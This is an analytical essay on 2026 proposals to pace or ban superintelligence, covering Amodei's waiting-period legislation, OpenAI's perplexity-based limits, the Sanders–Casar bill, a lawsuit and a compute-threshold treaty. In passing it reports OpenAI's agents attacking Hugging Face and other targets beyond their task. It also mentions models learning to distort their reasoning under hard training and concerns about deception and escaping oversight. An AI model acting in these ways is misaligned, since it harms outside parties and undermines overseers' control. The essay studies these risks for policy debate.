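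"Pacing" is nearly as vague a term as "superintelligence". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice, so opponents attack plans no one has proposed and supporters promise benefits that may never appear. By December, two plans were fairly specific. Amodei wants a law that lets the government block dangerous training and makes companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Neither plan has legal force, and Amodei's waiting period would probably gain a few months, although he hopes for a year or two.

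### Why AI that does AI research makes timing urgent

Testing a model, studying its failures and passing a law all take human time, which runs short if AI speeds up AI research.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks models' "time horizon", the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for today's public models on new, harder tasks. It doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold while Congress spent a year on a bill. But most of the tasks are software problems with checkable answers, and AI may improve more slowly at work that is harder to score.

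AI companies' own figures show how much of their research they already hand over to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain, but the increase is very large. OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

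Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. When agents succeeded at tasks lasting four to eight hours, a person had helped at least once in more than half the cases. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human help, has not happened yet.

### The employees' letter

Several events in 2026 made it respectable to discuss a slowdown inside AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists Anthropic's disclosure in April that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging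 Face.

A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

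The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. It also sets no trigger for a later slowdown and places no obligations on the companies, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. Its request is still sensible, because a slowdown needs some way to check that competitors are slowing down too, and governments could not invent one in the middle of an emergency. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similarly conditional terms. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the company's view that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

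OpenAI published Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted companies' voluntary safety policies to become widely mandated safety bars that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also made a good argument against slowing down, that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend computer systems from other AI.

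### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He thought a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage.

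In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. Studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
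2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the second and third depend on others. The essay did not set a capability level at which any limit would apply.

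*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined legislation that filled in much of the detail. The legislation would cover only companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

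The government could also block a model's release, its internal use or its training. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow a defined process and are not "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This power would go well beyond the White House Accord, under which no outsider can stop a training run. It would also apply before release, and several of the models that caused incidents in 2026 were still being tested when they did so.

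Two further rules would limit the speed of development. The first would bar a model "with significantly greater capabilities" from helping to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that period substantially. The second, as Parekh (2026) describes it in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, would set capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model that crossed one without matching gains in safety and security.

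Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. It postponed training its next model from November until at least January, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh adds that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. These steps slow Anthropic in a race where, by Amodei's account, American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei calls them experiments, so the company has not promised to continue them.

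### How much time a waiting period would buy

A 60-day wait doesn't stop research for 60 days. Researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only a little worse.

METR's figures give a rough idea of how much worse. If horizons double every 3.6 months (about 110 days) and the newest model has a horizon of 27 hours, a model from 60 days earlier has a horizon of:

27 × 2^(−60/110) ≈ 18.5 hours.

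With a 90-day wait the figure is about 15 hours, and with Anthropic's 14-day wait it is about 25. The rule would leave AI researchers with somewhat weaker tools at every moment, and those tools would go on improving. (Real models arrive in jumps, and a horizon isn't a direct measure of usefulness in research.)

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the same group's model to study earlier milestones. In that model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar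 work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week postponement of training delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued.

The two analyses share a model, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland also stresses how uncertain the figures are. But the model would have to be badly wrong for a 60-day wait to produce the year or two that Amodei wants. The agency's power to extend the wait therefore matters more than the initial 60 days.

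Lifland supports the evaluators, the testing and the government's power to block models. He doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements, because no one can measure the risk well, but he would still rather officials made the decisions than companies. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. He would race, slowly, only if China refused.

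Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first and people would lose its benefits. He would protect the American lead with tighter controls on chip exports, limits on China's remote use of data centres and better security for model weights. If these measures worked, American developers could be more cautious. The measures might also increase the hostility that *Racing to the Precipice* identifies as a danger in races.

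The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

### Altman and Brockman's evolving limits

Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It limits how capable AI may become, whereas a waiting period limits how quickly its capabilities grow. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". "Superintelligence" here has roughly its research meaning.

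Laboratories would agree on a limit and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before anyone passed it. They could then set a higher limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew and people's own abilities increased. The two executives wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

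They wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is an unusual concession for a superintelligence company, because it means that solving alignment would not be enough to justify building the most capable system possible.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who must do what | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | The US government should help to build tools for a slowdown | Nobody, because it is a request |
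| Amodei's first essay, September | No specified level of ability | Companies admit evaluators, then companies and governments agree on limits | Evaluators check, and governments would have to support any limits |
| Amodei's second essay, November | The training or internal use of a new frontier model | Companies assess it, submit it for testing and wait 60 to 90 days before it assists capability research | A government agency that could block the model |
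| Altman and Brockman, November | A model about to pass an agreed limit | Its developer shows that safeguards are adequate | Unsettled, since the laboratories would first have to agree |

The enforcer is the weakest part of OpenAI's plan. In 2023 the company wanted an international authority to inspect large projects. If the laboratories alone judged each other's safeguards, each would have to choose between stopping a rival and preserving its own chance of approval.

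### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on AI ability requires a numerical measure of it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a "base model" to predict the next token (word fragment) in a huge collection of text. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later methods mainly make use of that intelligence.

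Suppose a test text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Take the natural logarithm of each probability, drop the minus sign, and average the results:

log-perplexity = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 4 = 1.04.

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the correct tokens 80%, 50%, 80% and 50%:

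log-perplexity = (0.22 + 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.69) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.46,

which is a perplexity of about 1.6. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score into the geometric mean probability that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

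| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Small changes in the score can accompany enormous changes in what a model can do. Laboratories might agree, for example, not to train a model below 0.70 on a shared test until outside auditors confirm that the developer can monitor and control it. The next limit could be 0.65. Developers watch this score during training, so they could stop a run before it crossed the limit.

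METR's analysis shows how soon such a limit could matter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's scores for loss, also called log-perplexity, across 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

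At the old rate, a laboratory with a model at 0.76 would take 2.7 years to reach a limit of 0.70. At the new rate it would take less than five months:

(0.76 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years.

The faster trend is based on less than a year of releases by one company, tested on one kind of text, so it does not provide a reliable forecast. But if negotiators set a limit assuming the old rate would continue, models could exceed that limit before the agreement took effect.

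### Kaplan's reply and other doubts about the measure

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and lead author of a 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning.

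Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results, such as a correct proof or working code. It usually comes after pretraining, so it can make a model much better at long tasks without changing the base model's score. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI has observed that written reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity either. A laboratory that had reached its limit could therefore keep the same base model and put all its resources into reinforcement learning.

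That might make models less safe. Pachocki, who proposed the yardstick, warned in *An Alien Mind* that a model with generally aligned thoughts can learn to distort them if it is trained enough on very hard objectives. The limit would encourage that kind of training.

Companies could also game the test. They usually want high scores, but a company near the limit would benefit from a low one. It could leave text resembling the test out of its training data, then teach the model the missing skills later. Keeping the test text secret would help, but an independent party would have to choose it and run every company's models on it.

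O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that prediction scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Laboratories could largely fix this by measuring loss per character. O'Shei's other objection is harder to answer, because no one can tell from a prediction score what an agent will do with access to a real computer system.

Perplexity also does not measure how far a model exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Someone would have to decide which score corresponds to which degree of superiority, and Pachocki himself writes that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence.

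The measure is still useful as one indicator among several, which is how Mowshowitz (2026) treats it in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who would rather base pacing on it than on computing power, since much recent progress comes from using the same computing power more efficiently. A sudden fall in loss could prompt closer testing even if it didn't automatically stop a project.

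### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call in September, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Support was weaker in Washington. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

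The charge has some basis. If everyone slows down, the company in front is more likely to stay there, and testing and evaluators cost money that a new competitor may not have. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to moderate it.

But several details of the plan don't suit a company seeking protection. Start-ups far from the frontier would be exempt, and the power to block training would apply first to the leading companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking favorable rules would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

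Sacks and Karpf both suspect Amodei's motives. Sacks uses that suspicion to argue against the legislation, while Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, which strengthens the case for public regulation. Amodei now largely agrees with Karpf about self-regulation, on the grounds that a single company that defects could put everyone at risk.

### The charge that Anthropic is racing

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who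 want AI to develop faster, so they probably agree more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do instead. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it is running a "race to the top", in which its safety practices attract staff and customers, which pushes competitors to copy them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example has some influence even from second place, so it could slow down and keep part of the benefit.

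The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The commitment had been in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and version 3.0 removed it. Anthropic explained that governments had been slow to act and that tests of dangerous abilities were often inconclusive. It also argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Kaplan told *Time* that month that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

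The last of these reasons is the usual argument for having careful developers at the frontier, and it may well be right about a long pause. It is also a reason to put little weight on promises like the old one. Anthropic made that commitment when the danger seemed distant and withdrew it as its models became more capable, which is when it might have had an effect. Amodei still writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic's own leaders would have to decide that.

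The November delay shows that Anthropic will give up a few weeks voluntarily. For any longer delay, Amodei wants a law that also binds his competitors. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a pacing law would need many Republican votes.

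## Proposals to ban superintelligence

Some campaigners and politicians want governments to ban superintelligence, either permanently or until experts agree that it would be safe. Plans to pace AI, by contrast, would still let companies build it eventually.

A ban that covers only superintelligence would affect no product now on sale, so many people can support it, but companies would have little idea what to stop doing today. An enforceable ban has to rely on something inspectors can measure, such as computing power, so it would also stop work on many systems that are far from superintelligent.

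### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". No current system meets this description, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

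The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates and calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatures and had at least 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The range of signatories shows that the worry crosses party lines, but people who choose to sign a statement are not a representative sample of the public.

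The institute's March 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anyone could have checked whether a laboratory had paused, and none of the leading ones had. The 2025 statement has no date or measurable limit, so people who expect superintelligence in a century and people who want to stop next month's training run can both sign it.

The statement also leaves "development" undefined. If the word means only the final step that produces a superintelligence, the statement would forbid nothing that companies do now. If it covers any work meant to produce one, the statement would forbid much of what OpenAI and Meta say they are doing. Even the signatories interpret the statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which is milder than "prohibition"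 suggests.

### How anyone could show that the conditions were met

The statement doesn't say who would decide when to lift the prohibition. An international panel like the one behind the report by Bengio and colleagues could assess scientific opinion, or someone could survey researchers. Many respondents to Grace's 2023 survey saw a serious chance of disaster, so there was no consensus on safety then. It is harder to say what would count as a consensus. If 90% of researchers were confident of safety and 10% still expected disaster, supporters and opponents of lifting the ban could each cite the survey as proof that they were right.

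A bigger problem is how to get evidence that superintelligence is safe. Engineers usually agree that a machine is safe after they have tested it, but a ban on building superintelligence would also prevent testing it. Researchers would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, which might behave differently.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests some more concrete conditions. One is that alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in their field. Another is an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Outsiders could check the record, but they would still have to judge whether success with weaker systems was likely to carry over to a superintelligence.

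Governments could test public support through polls, elections or referendums, but they would first have to decide whose support counts. An American company might cite an American poll, but a catastrophe would also kill people in countries where nobody was polled. Opinion can change quickly too, for example after an expensive advertising campaign.

The condition is still worth having because people might reasonably reject even a perfectly safe superintelligence. For instance, it could take over most paid work, and scientists have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should accept that.

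### The Sanders–Casar bill

*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders backed in March, quotes the statement in support of halting the construction of AI data centres.

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

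*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines "artificial superintelligence" itself, so the official renaming of AI should not change the bill's scope. The term covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is broad, since matching people at many tasks is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. The bill's summary also doesn't specify which people a system must match. Today's frontier models probably don't qualify if the standard is the best expert in each field. If it is the average adult, they arguably qualify already, and the new department would have to supervise their destruction.

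A system also counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however broad or narrow its abilities. This criterion better fits the argument that superintelligence is dangerous, because it concerns what the system could do to people. But a regulator can't safely test for it by letting a system try.

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the capacity to help design biological weapons, modify their own functions or deceive humans. Any model that writes fluently can presumably write a convincing lie, so a strict reading of the deception criterion would cover ordinary chatbots. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and a court might interpret it more narrowly, but a company could not tell from this wording which of its current models it would be allowed to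 keep.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes more enthusiastic supporters from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including a DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

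On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes this as part of a political strategy centred on human survival and a superintelligence ban. The declaration has no legal effect, because only a president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. That improves the chance of a hearing, but many Democrats may prefer weaker rules, and Trump could veto a ban.

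In the speech, Sanders conceded that experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). That is a good argument for a ban with minor drawbacks, but a ban on systems that merely match people at many tasks could have major ones.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

Since late 2024, the advocacy group ControlAI has briefed British politicians one at a time about the risk of extinction, then asked each to support a public statement. The group says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office. By 5 May 2026 it had reported 125 signatories from across the parties, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside evaluation. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

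These signatories haven't all endorsed a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but it asks the government only to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A politician could sign it while supporting nothing stricter than compulsory safety tests.

ControlAI itself wants more. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, says in California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* that countries should prohibit superintelligence, which he defines as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upset international stability. This definition depends on what a system can do to a country, so a system could meet it by being very good at hacking and evading control, without leading in every field.

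The group has also given the government a full draft bill. The campaign has been good at making the subject respectable in Parliament, but its list of names is evidence of support for regulation, not for a prohibition.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court, seeking action that Congress had not taken. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Seven weeks earlier, the Alliance had wanted something more measured than Sanders's bill.

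*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Such an order would block even models far less capable than superintelligence, while leaving Microsoft and every Chinese developer free to continue.

The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence among the allegedly unlawful practices. No statute explicitly prohibits these practices, so the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that existing law covers them. They must also show that the companies' conduct has harmed them in a way the law recognises, which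 is difficult when the worst harm has not happened. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

The complaint cites the executives' warnings and recent cyberattacks by AI systems. The warnings are useful evidence because a company will find it awkward to deny a danger that its chief executive has described in public. But if courts start to treat such statements as admissions, company lawyers will advise executives to stop making them, which would leave the public knowing less about the risks.

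### How inspectors could enforce a ban

In September 2026 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but wanted "practical solutions" (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). The most detailed plan for an international ban is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

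The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would presume that anyone who broke its limits without permission was trying to build such a system, so inspectors would not have to recognise one.

Most of those limits are compute thresholds, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The chip limit is measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a powerful AI chip.

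| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training between the monitoring line and those limits | More than 10²² operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed methods |
| Training below the monitoring line | Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
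| Keeping connected AI chips | Computing capacity of more than 16 H100s | Only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also wanted a margin in case training methods improved.

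The chip limit supports the training limits. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them running at half their capacity would do:

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

At that rate, reaching 10²² operations takes about a week, and reaching 10²⁴ takes about two years. A hobbyist or small company with fewer chips could run small experiments but would need years to train a forbidden model. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so very few individuals would be affected.

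Governments would have 120 days to find all larger groups of chips and bring them into declared facilities. Inspectors there could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun samples of the computing work to check that it matched what the owner had reported. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. This is fairly practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them.

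If one country suspected another of breaking the treaty, it could request an inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. But approval would require consensus on a council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence agencies and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a forbidden project. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a similar deterrence scheme, but the treaty would authorise the attack in advance.

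The table below compares how the more restrictive proposals would affect four activities. Some entries are judgements, because the proposals leave important terms undefined.

| Activity | Statement on Superintelligence | Sanders–Casar bill | Lawsuit | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access to a current frontier model | Allowed | Unclear, because the model may count as superintelligent | Allowed | Allowed on monitored chips |
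| Training a slightly better general model | Probably allowed | Paused until the new department has rules | Forbidden to the defendants | Forbidden at the scale companies now use |
| Training a specialised medical model | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed, with possible exemptions from the limits |
| Building a superintelligence | Forbidden until both conditions are met | Forbidden permanently | Forbidden to the defendants | Forbidden until the coalition lifts the ban |

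The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, which in November 2025 did not seem able to do much to advance AI research. Claude has since begun to lead a substantial share of Anthropic's AI research, so inspectors would now have to check what existing models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that such controls would be more invasive.

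### Objections and replies

Many critics would object most strongly to the restrictions on research. The draft would ban work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. It would allow research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease. But a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one, and researchers can't always tell in advance.

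Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but argue that a limit on computing power would soon fail without it. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about a hundredth as many in just over four years:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴·² ≈ 10²².

The model would then fall within the range that nobody monitors. This is a convincing argument that a treaty based on computing power needs some control over research, but it also shows how much a ban would have to cover. Under the draft, a technical body would decide which research is forbidden. Scher and colleagues cite American law on nuclear secrets as a precedent but acknowledge that courts have never settled whether parts of it violate the right to free speech.

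A ban would also delay benefits. Someone with a disease that a more capable AI might have cured would suffer a real loss, even if superintelligence would have been disastrous. The draft would let people keep today's AI and go on developing specialised tools. That would preserve many benefits, but general models have recently produced some of the most impressive scientific results, and the draft would prevent the development of larger and better models. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Readers who share the sceptics' view of the danger will find the loss much too great.

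A national ban would not cover foreign projects and could miss secret ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a serious weakness of the lawsuit, and of the Sanders–Casar bill unless the negotiations it calls for produce international agreements.

Even a treaty with China would have to catch cheats. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s and probably ones with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. By the calculation above, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the forbidden level of training in about 12 days:

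2 years × 16 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 12 days.

The low limit provides some protection, because a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be well behind today's best. A secret project using 100 times as much computation would need more than three years on the same chips, or a much larger building. Small-scale cheating might therefore go unnoticed without being immediately dangerous, as long as training methods did not improve.

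Enforcement would also give governments a great deal of power. They would track chips, interview researchers and monitor where some of them worked. Chinese inspectors could refuse permission for a medium-sized training run in California, and it would be hard to persuade an administration that rejects global governance of AI to accept this. Countries outside the council would have to follow rules that they could not veto.

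Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse because a successful superintelligence project might give unmatched power to between one and ten people. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and control exports, and that narrow legal authority and transparency could limit abuse. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but if it is a long way off or impossible, governments would gain surveillance powers without preventing any harm from it.

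### Do people want a ban?

In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement, 64% thought "superhuman AI" should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* contrasts this with the 5% who supported the status quo.

The gap is large, but the wording probably made it larger. The institute described the status quo as fast, unregulated development, which even people fairly relaxed about AI might not choose. The 64% also combines people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe with people who would never accept it. "Superhuman" need not mean superintelligent either, since chess programs are superhuman only at chess.

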